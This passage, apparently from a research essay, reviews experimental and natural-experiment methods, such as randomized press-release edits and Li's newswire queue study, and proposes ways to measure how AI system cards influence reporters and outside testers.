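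A researcher could also pair a model released with a full card with a similar one released without it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no safety report, would be an obvious candidate. The two models should be alike in ability, price, number of users and how easily outsiders can access them. Even a close match wouldn't account for why one company published and the other refused. Reuel and colleagues found a large difference in detail between developers' reports and outsiders', but their comparison wasn't designed to show whether either group's choices affected the other's.

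### Giving readers different versions

An experiment solves most of these problems because everyone reads about the same model and is randomly assigned an account of it. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 people who worked in media. Participants chose between two AI models for a job such as subtitling broadcasts, then read about a past accident and the models' risk sections, and could change their choice. They saw the original risk sections for one pair of models and, for another pair, versions generated by the researchers' software, which ranked the risks, tied them to particular uses and suggested remedies.

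Developers and designers named more risks after reading the new versions. For media workers, the group closest to reporters, the improvement in their explanations was small enough to be due to chance. Developers changed their choice of model 82% of the time with the new version and 76% with the original; for designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. Rao and colleagues also stress that the new version made people less confident and more cautious. Developers and media workers did become less confident after reading a risk section, but the extra fall with the new version wasn't statistically significant.

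Other experiments mainly measure readers' opinions of a document or of AI. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a short card did better than a longer report on every measure among developers and compliance experts, though some found it too simple for complex decisions. The experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is designed to measure how different warnings affect people's trust in health answers from chatbots. Readers have to wait five seconds on each warning and then rate its importance, so they probably pay more attention than someone skimming a system card.

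An experimenter could ask each reader to divide ten tests among a fixed list of subjects. Half would first read a card that opens with biological weapons, and half would read a card with the same facts that opens with deleted files. The experimenter could then calculate spread and overlap for each group, as for Calder. Volume would have to be measured in real life, because every reader in the experiment has the same number of tests.

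In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran a trial with nine British press offices. They randomly chose which of 312 press releases would get suggestions for more careful wording, such as "may increase cancer risk" where a study had found only a correlation, and then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

In a randomized trial, Adams and colleagues suggested edits to press releases to bring their claims in line with the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the release, and 52% otherwise. The gap is small partly because press offices could reject the edits and many of the other releases were already careful. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording instead, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time for careful releases and 32% for the rest. That comparison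 isn't randomized, and press offices that accept careful wording may differ in other ways. The trial found no sign that careful releases got less coverage, which is relevant to companies that leave caveats out of launch posts because they worry about losing reporters' interest.

An AI company could copy this trial by randomly choosing which of several important findings opens each summary. The largest developers release too few models to get an answer soon this way, but a site like Hugging Face could run the trial on thousands of small models.

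Researchers could also randomise the coverage without any AI company's help. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, 48 mostly small American outlets agreed to publish articles on approved subjects on randomly assigned dates, and public discussion of those subjects increased. A similar group could write about a neglected passage in an existing system card in a randomly chosen week, while researchers watched for new tests.

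### A queue on reporters' screens

Chance sometimes randomises how long a disclosure stays visible. Li (2018), in *Beyond attention*, noticed that companies like to publish press releases exactly on the hour, when reporters at news agencies are watching a live feed of them. Each new release appears at the top of the screen and pushes the others down, so one that arrives just ahead of fifty others vanishes almost at once, while one at the end of the rush stays in view. Companies have little control over their place in the order, since at least one major service lets them schedule a release only to the minute.

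Li took 131,683 press releases issued in the first ten seconds of an hour between 2006 and 2017, and counted how many others followed each one in the next 30 seconds. This count was not clearly related to the company's size or age, or to how positive the news was, although all three helped predict how much coverage a release received. Releases followed by more others got less coverage from Dow Jones Newswire. Li could therefore use the count to separate the effects of coverage from the effects of whatever made a story newsworthy.

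Li estimates that doubling the coverage of an announcement increased searches of the company's official filings by 31% over two days, and the number of analysts issuing earnings forecasts by 78%. Li seems to have taken these percentages directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale. The usual conversion for a doubling gives about 24% and 72%, which are still large. The effect on analysts was gone after two days, and the effect on searches after five.

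Several checks support the result. The queue didn't predict coverage on the day before the release, and it didn't affect the automated service that republishes some releases without a reporter. It also made no difference in quiet hours. The result held when the releases crowding the screen came from private companies, which investors have little reason to follow minute by minute.

Financial institutions responded at least as strongly as other investors, so coverage alerted professionals too. This gives reason to hope that news about a system card leads experts to examine it. But Li measured only how much attention the company in the news received. An analyst who wrote an extra forecast about that company may have set aside work on another, so the study can't show whether attention overall widened or narrowed.

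The queue won't work for the best-known AI documents, because a reporter who covers AI will notice a new system card from Anthropic or OpenAI whatever else is on the screen. It might work for the many listed companies that announce AI products through the same press release services, if a researcher counted outside tests of the products instead of searches of financial filings. The first half of that study could use Li's data with little change.

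For system cards, researchers would need other chance events that affect reporters but not testers. A large unrelated story that breaks on release day, such as an earthquake or a surprise resignation, might work. A rival's launch would not, because companies may time their releases around each other and a rival's model also takes up testers' time. The same checks would apply. For example, if the earthquake appears to change how many tests outsiders ran the week before, the comparison is flawed.

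Li also had the American regulator's records of who opened which filing and when. The equivalent for AI would be records of which sections of a card people read and whether they then downloaded the test code. Companies that publish their cards on their own websites probably already have much of this data, and could release it without naming readers.
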